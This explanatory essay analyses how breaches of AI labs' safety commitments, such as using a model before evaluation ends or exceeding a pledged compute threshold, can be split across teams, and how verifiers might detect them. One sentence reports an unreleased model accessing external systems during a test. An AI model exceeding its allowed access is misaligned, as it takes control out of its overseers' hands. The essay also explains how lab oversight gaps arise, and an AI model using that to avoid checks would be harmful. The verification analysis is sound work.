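# Breaches of AI safety commitments split across teams so that no insider sees the whole

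## Safety commitments, divided labs and insiders as witnesses

A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise about how it will train, test, secure or release its AI models. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have made many such promises since 2023. Some are voluntary, some are part of a pledge with rivals, and some are backed by law. Whether a lab keeps its promises depends mostly on what happens inside the company, so its employees have much of the evidence. But a large lab divides its work among many teams, and a breach can involve several of them without looking like a breach to any one team.

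A hypothetical lab has promised not to use a new model inside the company, a step known as internal deployment, until the model's safety evaluation is complete. On Monday, the infrastructure team fills a routine request to reserve chips for a model it knows only by a code name. On Wednesday, the team that maintains the staff's coding assistant connects the assistant to that model. This breaks the lab's promise, because the evaluation team is only halfway through its tests for dangerous capabilities, with a report due at the end of the month. Nobody notices the breach, because the infrastructure team doesn't know what testing remains, the coding assistant team assumes that somebody signed off, and the evaluators don't know that colleagues are already using the model.

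Each team here holds a fragment, a part of the breach that looks innocent on its own. The combined view, meaning the records that together establish the breach, consists of just the date of the switch, the date the evaluation ended, and proof that both concern the same model. A coordinator, someone who directs the separate steps and knows how they fit together, might have arranged the breach, or it might have happened unintentionally during a busy week. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a frontier lab deliberately splitting a breach in this way. The problem is worth studying because labs already divide their work and information along these lines.

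### What developers promise

Many promises start in a company's own framework, a document that sets out which risks the company watches for and how it will respond. A framework often contains a threshold, a level of computing power or dangerous capability at which the developer must take some action or stop.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version, which it called a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026) and said was meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to Anthropic's change log, an April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit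 Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

OpenAI's equivalent is the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version (2025) focuses on three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities. An internal safety group reviews the test results and safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By then, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement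 learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

These revisions matter for detection because conduct breaks a commitment only if it violates the text in force at the time. An employee who remembers the 2023 promise could report, in good faith, something that the July 2026 text allows.

Rivals can also make a pledge together. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the newest one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, a company team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The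 accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that several of the practices were already in place. All four layers concern checking, and none limits what a company may train or how fast. The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws asked for a pledge of that stricter kind the same month, in the California State Senate's *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement to pace frontier AI*.

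State laws make some safety commitments legally binding. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies have the power to check. OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. A team at OpenAI could presumably break one of those stricter practices without breaking any legal duty.

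### Why rivals need evidence

A lab that holds back alone loses time, and perhaps customers and investors, while a competitor that quietly carries on gets ahead.

Suppose a lab gains *s* by waiting if its rival also waits, and loses *l* if it waits alone, both compared with not waiting. If the lab puts the probability that its rival will wait at *p*, waiting is the better choice when *p* × *s* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *l*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *l* / (*s* + *l*). If the loss from waiting alone is three times the gain from mutual restraint, the lab has to be more than 75 percent sure that its rival will wait. Evidence that the rival is complying can make the lab that confident.

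This assumes that a lab prefers to wait once it knows its rival is waiting, which may be too optimistic. If a lab does best by racing while its rival waits, trusting the rival won't stop it from racing. It will keep its promise only if it expects a breach to be discovered and to harm it. So each lab needs evidence about whether the others are keeping their promises, and needs to know that the others can get such evidence about it.

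Outsiders can see a product launch, but they can't easily confirm that a training run did not happen or see how a company uses its own model internally. OpenAI's pause in August became public because OpenAI announced it. Anthropic likewise announced that it would delay the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Both statements may well be true, but a competitor deciding whether to hold back as well would want evidence beyond the companies' own word.

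In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Employees are already on site, handle the requests and schedules, and often know what a piece of work is for, which a log may not record. They are one source of evidence among several, and whistleblower programmes are one way for a verifier (an outside party that checks whether a developer kept its commitments) to draw on it.

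### A promise to wait

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, contains a promise that would need such evidence. It outlines a possible US law that would, among other things, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. According to the passage reproduced in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" would go through a waiting period, at first of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which its developer could not use it to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

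Anthropic is adopting a shorter version on its own, as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. The Straits Times saw the difference between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the commercial pressure on the labs. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small. Lifland is less critical. His group's modelling suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. He considers the figures for the longer wait highly uncertain, and those for the shorter wait are presumably at least as uncertain.

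Checking the 14-day promise requires knowing when training ended, whether the model advances the frontier, who used it during the following fortnight, and for what purpose. The training team knows when training ended, the evaluators are best placed to judge whether the model advances the frontier, and usage records may show who used it. Purpose is harder to establish. Amodei notes that labs have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, and he wants a principled line somewhere between those jobs and a model that builds its own successor. Under Anthropic's wording, a safety researcher who studies the new model's behaviour on day five keeps the promise, but a colleague who uses it that afternoon to improve the next model's training method breaks it. The two sessions could look much alike in a log, though the people who set the tasks would know the difference.

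A short wait is also hard to police from outside. An audit that takes a month finishes well after the fortnight is over, too late to stop any breach it finds. An employee could in principle speak up on day three, but only if they know both that the wait applies and what the work is for.

### How labs divide information

The best-known account of a lab restricting what its staff may know concerns OpenAI. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the company, reported that OpenAI ran projects under a system of "tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) says that only team members whom the company had "read into" a project had access to its information, and that the restrictions covered code, data and even conversations. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says that during work on o1, a reasoning model from 2024,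 only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Both articles draw on the Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

A tent is a compartment, a group of staff who may see certain information that colleagues outside the group may not. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but that more people later got access to the particular things they needed. The change surely helped people get work done, but its effect on oversight is less clear. An all-or-nothing rule leaves some people who see a whole project, while finer permissions let more people in but may show each of them only part of it.

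Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), after leaving, that it was "a very secretive place" with "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions" (Slack is the chat service on which nearly all of the company's communication ran). Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* described this as strict compartmentalisation with "layered permissions", which is stronger than what he wrote. French-Owen also describes one giant shared code repository, engineers who moved between teams overnight, and executives who regularly joined in on Slack. So the company restricted some access, but people and information still moved a good deal between teams. His account ends in mid-2025, and practice may have changed since.

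OpenAI had legitimate reasons to compartmentalize its work. It believed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a rival model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation, and SiliconANGLE reports that this sped up the tightening. Compartments would do little against distillation, which needs only a model's answers, but they do protect unpublished methods. McKay dates the first changes to the summer of 2024, before the DeepSeek affair, and points to wider fears of espionage, citing the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. A thief can use a stolen algorithm almost at once. Model behavior has since become another reason for tight controls. eWeek reports that OpenAI was tightening permissions across its research systems in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external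 systems during a test.

Labs also make commitments about security. A lab that restricts access to a model may be keeping one of them while making it harder for staff to see whether it keeps its other commitments, so compartmentalization is not evidence of a breach.

Employees miss much of what happens at their company for reasons other than secrecy. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in French-Owen's year there, and its research, product and sales staff worked to very different timescales. Three or four prototypes of the coding tool Codex existed before the company settled on a launch. French-Owen also came across half a dozen separate code libraries for jobs like managing queues. He attributes the duplication to a habit of letting each team decide how to do its own work.

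For someone trying to detect a breach, specialization and compartmentalization differ in what happens when an employee asks a question. A specialist can usually find out whether the evaluation is finished by sending a message, but nothing prompts them to ask. An employee outside a compartment may be refused an answer, or may not know that there is anything to ask about. The three teams in the constructed case had no compartments between them, so anyone on the tools team could have asked the evaluators on Wednesday morning whether they were done.

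## How one breach becomes several innocent-looking facts

If the coding assistant team had asked the evaluators when testing would finish, they would have got a date, but that date means little to anyone who doesn't also know when staff began using the model. Most safety commitments are like this, because whether the developer kept them depends on how several facts relate. When no team knows enough of those facts to compare them, every team can miss the breach, even if all their records are accurate.

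### Four kinds of condition

Some commitments cap a total, such as the computing power used in training. Suppose a lab promises that at most 50 people will have access to the files of an unreleased model, as a precaution against theft. The research group gives access to 22 people, infrastructure to 18 and product to 15. Each group is far below the limit, and any two together list at most 40 people, but the three counts add up to 55. To find the true total, the groups have to compare names as well as numbers. If six engineers each appear on two of the lists, only 49 people have access and the lab has kept its promise.

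Someone can have all the numbers and still not know the total. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) illustrates this with a reader who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and has to say whether they make five dollars. The reader doesn't know until they add the amounts and get $4.94.

Other commitments require events to happen in a certain order, usually that testing must finish before use begins. The evaluators know when they finished, and the product team knows when it switched the model on. Pooling this information lets people compare the two dates, but they also have to agree on what the dates mean. An evaluation might end when the last test runs, when somebody signs the report, or when a committee accepts it. If the launch falls between those moments, whether it breaks the commitment depends on which one counts as the end.

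A third sort of commitment requires the model in use to be the one that the evaluators tested. Developers may keep training a model while evaluators work on a saved copy, so the version that staff use can be newer than the one in the report. The evaluators see a report and the product team sees an approval, both for a model with the same name. If the teams pool what they have, they can compare the files themselves, for instance through a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, which almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but it doesn't by itself show a breach, because the commitment may allow small updates without a new test. Somebody then has to judge whether this update was small.

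Completeness, meaning that the lab ran every test it promised, is probably the hardest condition to check from what separate teams know. Suppose a framework requires four tests and three teams have run one each. Each team assumes that somebody else handled the rest. Pooling their results shows only that three tests were run. To establish a breach, an investigator also needs the list of required tests and good reason to believe that nobody at the company or a contractor ran the fourth. A register that every testing team must use could supply that reason. If only one team can run the missing test, its members know that they didn't run it, but they may not know that the framework required it.

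### Knowledge that a group has and its members lack

Computer scientists call this situation distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if a person who had every member's knowledge would know that fact. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines the term for networks of processors that exchange messages, but the definition works for people too.

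Their formal version uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Member *i*'s information rules out some worlds and leaves open a set *W*ᵢ. Member *i* knows a fact if it is true in every world in *W*ᵢ. The group has distributed knowledge of the fact if it is true in every world in the intersection of all the sets *W*ᵢ, which contains the worlds that no member can rule out.

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) gives an example with two mothers, Alice and Betty. Each has a daughter who is either at the playground or at the library. Each girl has instructions to phone her mother if she is at the playground without the other. Suppose neither girl phones. Alice can infer that her daughter is not at the playground without Betty's, and Betty can infer the same about hers. Together these facts imply that the girls are in the same place, which neither mother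 knew. The mothers can draw these inferences from silence only because the girls reliably follow their instructions. A lab could interpret its evaluators' silence in the same way only if they had a duty to raise an alarm and the means to notice a problem.

Under Halpern and Moses's definition, a lab's staff have distributed knowledge of a breach if they hold the information among them, even if nobody is aware of the breach or has worked it out. Halpern and Moses call it "fact discovery" when a group goes from distributed knowledge of a fact to at least one member knowing it. Their example is detecting a deadlock, in which several processes are stuck because each is waiting for another. Detecting a split breach is a similar task.

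### Three teams and eight possible worlds

Return to the lab that promised not to use its new model internally until the evaluation was complete. Suppose now that the team behind the coding assistant, the tools team, knows the model only by a code name, Heron. Three teams hold one relevant fact each:

- The evaluators know that the new model's evaluation ended on the 28th.
- The tools team knows that staff gained access to Heron on the 14th.
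- The registry team, which keeps the list of code names, knows that Heron is the new model.

For simplicity, suppose that everyone knows the promise and each fact has only one alternative. The evaluation could have ended on the 7th instead, access could have begun on the 30th, and Heron could be an older model that passed its tests months ago. That makes eight possible worlds, and the lab broke its promise in only one.

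| World | Evaluation ended | Access to Heron began | Heron is | Promise | Teams that can rule this world out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | 28th | 14th | new model | broken | none |
| 2 | 28th | 14th | older model | kept | registry |
| 3 | 28th | 30th | new model | kept | tools |
| 4 | 28th | 30th | older model | kept | tools, registry |
| 5 | 7th | 14th | new model | kept | evaluators |
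| 6 | 7th | 14th | older model | kept | evaluators, registry |
| 7 | 7th | 30th | new model | kept | evaluators, tools |
| 8 | 7th | 30th | older model | kept | all three |

Each team's information alone leaves four worlds possible, and each pair's leaves two. The evaluators and the tools team know both dates, but Heron could still be the older model, as in world 2. The evaluators and the registry team know which model Heron is and when its testing ended, but staff might not have had it until the 30th, as in world 3. The tools and registry teams know that staff had the new model on the 14th, but its evaluation might have ended a week earlier, as in world 5. Only the combined information of all three teams rules out every world except world 1, so the three have distributed knowledge of the breach and no pair does. If only the legal department knew about the promise, the other three teams could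 compare everything they had without realising that the dates mattered.

A group's distributed knowledge can differ from what its members would learn by talking to each other, as Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) show in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*. The three teams can have distributed knowledge that "the lab broke its promise and the tools team doesn't know it", but once they have talked, the tools team does know, and the statement is false. Ågotnes and Wáng suggest reading distributed knowledge as what an outsider with access to every member's information would know, which is roughly the position of an auditor with full access. The distinction disappears for plain facts such as dates, since their logic implies that after complete sharing every member knows whatever plain facts the group had distributed knowledge of. But the distinction still matters to an investigator who wants to establish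 what the tools team knew on the 14th, before anyone compared notes.

Real people may also fail to draw the conclusion. *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (2023) models people who can know something without knowing that they know it. In some of these groups, no one member can reproduce all the others' inferences, but two members can between them, and what the group can work out depends on those two. Something similar could happen with an identity condition, where it might take an evaluator to see that a late round of training matters and an engineer to see that it happened. So sending every record to one reviewer may not be enough. Experiments suggest that groups whose members can talk to each other also often fail to pool what they know, for more ordinary reasons.

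### How much a fragment gives away

Two teams that pool their facts can't prove the breach in this example, but they have good grounds to suspect it. If all eight worlds are equally likely at the start, the probability of a breach is 1/8. It rises to 1/4 for someone who learns one team's fact, and to 1/2 for someone who learns two.

Cryptography shows what a split without such leakage would involve. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to divide a secret number into pieces so that any *k* of them recover it while *k* − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. If three pieces are to be required, the pieces are the values *q*(1), *q*(2), *q*(3) and so on of a curve *q*(*x*) = *D* + *ax* + *bx*², where *D* is the secret and *a* and *b* are random. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number.

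If the prime is 11, the secret is 7, and *q*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*², then the first three pieces are 1, 10 and 1. Together they give the secret, since 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 = −26, and adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. Someone with only the first two pieces learns nothing about the secret, because exactly one curve fits both pieces for each of the eleven possible secrets (a secret of 0, for example, fits 8*x* + 4*x*²), and all eleven are equally likely.

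Shamir's pieces can be this uninformative because they are random-looking numbers with no other use, but a team's fragment is part of its job, and the team usually has to understand something about the work to do it. The engineers who connect Heron to the coding assistant will see its answers, and if it writes much better code than the last model, they can guess what it is. Fragments also tend to occur together, as a new code name, a large reservation of chips and a busy evaluation team often do, so anyone who notices one can make a reasonable guess about the others. And people talk, or change teams and take what they know with them, as French-Owen's account of engineers moving overnight at OpenAI suggests.

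Fragments also collect near the top of an organisation. Shamir's paper describes a scheme for signing company cheques in which ordinary executives get one piece each, vice-presidents get two and the president gets three, so the president can sign alone. At a lab, this can happen without anyone designing it, because a director who attends both the evaluation meeting and the product meeting picks up a fragment at each.

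Secrecy can even create evidence when people have to work together. Jaspers (2019), in *Strong by concealment*, studied 14 Dutch cartels, groups of firms that secretly fixed prices, rigged bids or divided up markets. One cartel used abbreviations for its municipal clients. Its members got confused about which town each one meant, and a single mix-up led to 12 faxes. Engineers at a lab who can't tell which model a code name means would presumably also have to write to someone to find out.

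### How a split comes about

Sometimes a person divides the work on purpose. Diamantis warns that companies can split what they know among employees so that no one has all of it, and that some legal rules give them a reason to. Nobody has documented this at a frontier lab, and employees' recent complaints are about something else. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources warned that AI's power is growing faster than humans' ability to control it.

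Security rules can produce the same split as a side effect, as the code name does in the example. But someone normally keeps a record of what each code name refers to. The registry team can identify Heron for any authorized person who asks.

Specialisation can scatter knowledge without any rule requiring it. Diamantis argues that knowledge naturally disperses in large companies unless they work to prevent it. He cites an estimate that the Fortune 500 companies lost $31.5 billion in 2002 by failing to share knowledge, a loss no one would choose. He also mentions a ferry that capsized after negligence by many of its operator's employees, each of whom contributed a little. Scattered facts are weak evidence of intent, because big companies produce them every day.

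Exceptions can also accumulate. Suppose a promise allows up to 20 employees to try a model before its tests are complete, and over a month four managers each approve six testers. Any three of these approvals stay within the limit, but all four add up to 24 people. Each manager made a small, sensible-looking decision about their own team, and nobody decided to exceed the limit. Unlike in a breach that comes from specialisation, the managers knew about the rule and considered it, but each checked only their own request against it, without counting everyone else's.

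A breach can have more than one of these origins. A manager who wants early access to a model might take advantage of code names that the security staff introduced for good reasons. An accidental breach can also become deliberate if someone notices on the 20th that staff are using an untested model and decides to say nothing until the evaluation ends.

### Whether somebody must see the whole

Unlike an accidental breach, a deliberate split seems to require at least one person who knows everything. The coordinator has to choose steps that together break the promise, so they must know what it requires, which facts bear on it and which team will hold each one. In the example, a coordinator would know that Heron is the new model, that testing will still be going on when staff get access, and that the tools team doesn't know this.

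*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the employees who would have information about each of three types of violation of an AI agreement. All three lists include the officials who deliberate on, order or coordinate the violation. This analysis is plausible, but it isn't based on observed violations, since no such agreement exists.

Most of the 14 cartels Jaspers studied had a centre, in the form of a secretary, a chair or a shared set of records. Some theories of covert networks predict the opposite, because investigators are likely to find evidence at a centre. But the members were competitors who expected each other to cheat, so they met often and wrote down what they had agreed. Some used impersonal systems, such as price lists or a fixed rotation of contracts, which in theory could run with little contact. In practice they still needed meetings,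 which one cartel's secretary said would have been unnecessary if the firms had stuck to the list.

Complicated schemes may have the greatest need for central coordination. openscienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* summarises a 1993 study by Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner of price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The turbine conspiracy involved the most difficult and ambiguous decisions and was the most centralised, while the conspiracies over switchgear and transformers, which were more routine products, were looser. A breach that depends on test schedules, access dates and several versions of a model would presumably resemble the turbine conspiracy.

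The sample probably exaggerates how common a centre is, because the Dutch authority had already caught and fined all 14 cartels, and a cartel with a secretary and minutes is easier to prove than one without. A lab also differs from a cartel because its managers can give instructions without persuading rivals. And the junior people in cartels often knew what they were doing. *High Prices and Low-Level Conspirators* reports that senior executives generally start price-fixing schemes, but middle managers and ordinary salespeople do much of the work, including monitoring compliance and helping to hide the scheme. In one of Jaspers's cases, investigators saw maps of the illegal market division on the desks of commercial staff. So cartels support the idea that planned wrongdoing tends to have a centre, but they provide little evidence about whether a coordinator could hide the wrongdoing from everyone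 else.

An executive can also set up the conditions for a breach without learning whether one occurs. They could set a launch date that leaves too little time for testing, tell each team to report only to its own manager, and make it clear that nobody should bring them bad news about dates. A breach is then likely, but no one, including the executive, need ever know that Heron was in use before its tests were complete. A full witness is therefore guaranteed only when a coordinator plans the breach itself. Even then, the coordinator may not know whether each step happened on time, and is one of the people least likely to report the plan.

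When a breach is unplanned, there may be nobody who knows all of it, which in one respect makes it harder to discover than a planned one. But nobody involved has a reason to lie or alter the records, so someone who asks the right three questions should get honest answers.

### What a witness could report

An evaluator who tells a regulator everything they know can say that testing ended on the 28th, but if asked whether they have seen the lab break its promise, they would truthfully say no. A reporting channel limited to violations will therefore miss what the evaluator and the other two teams know.

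An evaluator who has heard from the tools team that access to Heron began on the 14th still can't prove a breach, but they can report both dates and say that the case depends on which model Heron is. The regulator then knows which fact to look for.

A single fragment becomes much more useful once the lab makes a specific declaration. Suppose the lab tells a verifier that the new model, code-named Heron, finished its evaluation on the 7th and went to staff on the 14th. This is world 5, and any evaluator can contradict that claim without knowing what Heron is or who has used it. If the lab instead declares that Heron is the older model, the registry team can contradict that.

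The same reasoning applies beyond this example. If the teams' combined information establishes a breach, then for each innocent world, at least one team must be able to rule it out. Otherwise that world would still be possible after the teams combined what they know. So any declaration that gives all the relevant facts and describes an innocent world must conflict with something at least one team knows. A vague declaration is safer for a lab with something to hide. In the example, "We evaluated every model before using it" is false, but none of the three teams could tell on its own.

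Baker and colleagues point out that employees who are unaware of a violation may still know something that contradicts a declaration. They suggest that a verifier let employees check the declarations about their own work, or ask them for information that should match those declarations. The method depends on reaching someone on the right team who is willing to answer truthfully, and Baker and colleagues accept that a developer might get every accomplice to lie if its work is compartmentalised enough and its staff are loyal enough.

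## Training past a pledged threshold

If a lab declares that it trained its newest model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications), there may be no team that knows the actual total, because labs train a model in stages that different departments often run. A limit on computation is the simplest example of a commitment that caps a total. A limit on dangerous capabilities also depends on facts from several teams, but those facts are harder to combine.

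### One limit, three teams

Engineers have a standard estimate of the computation needed to train a dense model, which uses all of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text:

*C* = 6*ND*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training run. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter.

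Suppose a lab has promised to commission an outside review before it trains any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its pretraining team, which runs the first and largest stage, trains a model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters on 6 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵

A second team then uses 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, and a product team uses another 1.2 × 10²⁵ to adapt the model to its application. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁶, 4 percent over the limit. No single team or pair of teams exceeds the limit, since the two largest jobs add up to 9.2 × 10²⁵.

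When the product team receives the model, the lab has 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations left before it reaches the pledged threshold. It breaks its promise two-thirds of the way through the smallest of the three jobs. The product team could have predicted the breach if it had known about the promise and the running total.

The formula is less useful for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many answers before it learns from them. The reinforcement learning team would probably instead multiply the number of chips it used by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reached. The same method works for the whole project. If the lab used 30,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, an average utilisation of 40 percent gives a total of 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. So someone who sees only the chip schedule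 can estimate the total without asking any of the three teams. But if utilisation was 38 percent, the total is 9.8 × 10²⁵, which is below the pledged threshold.

### What counts towards the total

Even with perfect measurements, the total depends on which operations the rule includes. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so it covers all three teams' work.

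Developers may train past California's threshold, but doing so brings them under the law, which among other things requires a public report when they release the model. The law also covers a developer that has started a training run and intends to use that much computing power. A planner who knows the budget for all three stages could therefore tell on the first day that the law applies, while the pretraining team, knowing only its own budget, would reasonably think it didn't.

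The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. In the example, pretraining alone uses seven times that many, so people could notice without combining figures from different teams. Division between teams matters most when the whole project's total is only slightly above a threshold.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to count training compute. The general rule is that developers should include all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If they train on generated data that isn't publicly accessible, they must count the compute used to generate it, including discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps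 the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because selecting the best 10 required all of them. A developer that merges several models' parameters into one counts the compute used to train each model.

The Commission leaves out evaluations, safety testing, and experiments that improve a model only through what staff learn from them. It also leaves out the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

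These choices can put the example's total above or below the threshold. Suppose half of the product team's operations went on experiments whose only contribution to the final model was what the staff learned from them. Suppose also that a fourth team used a model of the same size to generate 10¹³ tokens of private training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 0.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

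| Operations that the rule counts | Total | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | no |
| All work by the three teams | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | yes |
| The three teams' work, without the product team's experiments | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | no |
| The three teams' work without those experiments, plus all generated data | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | yes |

If the fourth team kept only a tenth of its data and the rule didn't count the rest, the last total would fall below the limit. So whether the total exceeds the limit can depend on discarded text that the other teams have never seen.

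Restarted runs are less clear, and neither California's definition nor the Commission's annex mentions them. Suppose a fault ruins a week of pretraining and the team goes back to an earlier saved copy. The chip schedule includes the lost week, but the formula leaves it out if *D* covers only the tokens that shaped the final model. Under the Commission's general rule, the lost week presumably doesn't count, because it contributed nothing to the model. If the team instead ran three versions side by side and kept the best, the case looks much more like the 100 samples, and someone would have to decide whether the two discarded versions count.

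Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, further widens the gap between a model's own total and the computation behind it, because the Commission does not count the parent model's training toward that total. If a lab trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10²⁵, the small model's total is 5 × 10²⁵ plus the operations used to generate the answers, if the answers are private. The large model still exceeds a limit of 10²⁶. An investigator therefore needs to know which model produced the training data and how large each run was.

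The Commission also accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If a limit of 10²⁶ had the same margin, a lab could in good faith report 8.0 × 10²⁵ for the model in the example, because 1.3 times that is 1.04 × 10²⁶. But the Commission expects developers to write down their method and assumptions, which a checker can then question.

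California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions. The state requires it to consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify them. Until then, an investigator should ask each team for all the compute it used, broken down by purpose, and then apply the counting rule, because teams that each report a single total may have followed different rules without knowing it.

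### Checking declarations against the chips

Baker and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting. A verifier estimates how much work a lab's known chips did over some period, then checks whether the lab's declared uses account for nearly all of it. A large gap suggests that the lab used the chips for something it didn't declare. The method covers only data centres the verifier knows about. Finding hidden ones and confirming that the declared runs happened as described require separate work.

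They outline three ways of doing it. The simplest is to count the hours that chips were active and assume the lab ran its declared work efficiently. In the example, 30,000 chips running for 100 days make 72 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, a chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the lab declares only the pretraining run, that accounts for 50 million chip-hours. The reinforcement learning and the product team's training would have taken the other 22 million.

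Another option is to estimate the number of operations from physical measurements, mainly the chips' power draw. The last option is to compare each job's physical signature, such as its power use over time, with the signature that the declared work should produce.

All of them involve sizeable errors. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, although around 50 percent is common in training. A cautious verifier would assume a high figure, so that an unusually efficient lab can't have computing power left over. But if the verifier assumes 50 percent and an honest lab achieved only 40, the lab can declare all three jobs and still account for only 58 million of its 72 million chip-hours, so a fifth of its computing power seems to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the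 utilisation labs can achieve in practice, and perhaps helping honest labs to reach it.

Repeated calculations cause a different error. During training, chips often recompute a result because that is quicker than fetching it from memory. Power sensors register the extra work, but 6*ND* and the European Commission both leave it out. An honest lab's hardware total can therefore be higher than the total that determines its legal duties.

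Estimating operations from power use is also imprecise, because a chip's energy efficiency depends on the kind of calculation, the cooling and the chip's wear. The training speed of Meta's Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. The same measurements may also fit either one amount of training or a different amount of inference (running a finished model), so the verifier may be left with several possible totals.

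Small violations of different kinds can also add up. A lab might leave a little work out of its declarations for known data centres and do a little more in undeclared ones, with neither amount large enough to matter alone. Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each separate check at half the overall threshold. The same precaution would help inside a company, where a team that had to request a review at 5 × 10²⁵ operations would do so well before the total reached 10²⁶.

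With errors of this size, compute accounting could expose a big training run that the lab never declared, but it couldn't show that a total was 4 percent over the pledged threshold. Baker and colleagues intend it for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and some of the sensors and models it needs don't exist yet. An insider with access to company-wide computing records could instead read the chip-hours from the scheduler, and would mainly need to find out what each job was for.

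### When the threshold is a capability

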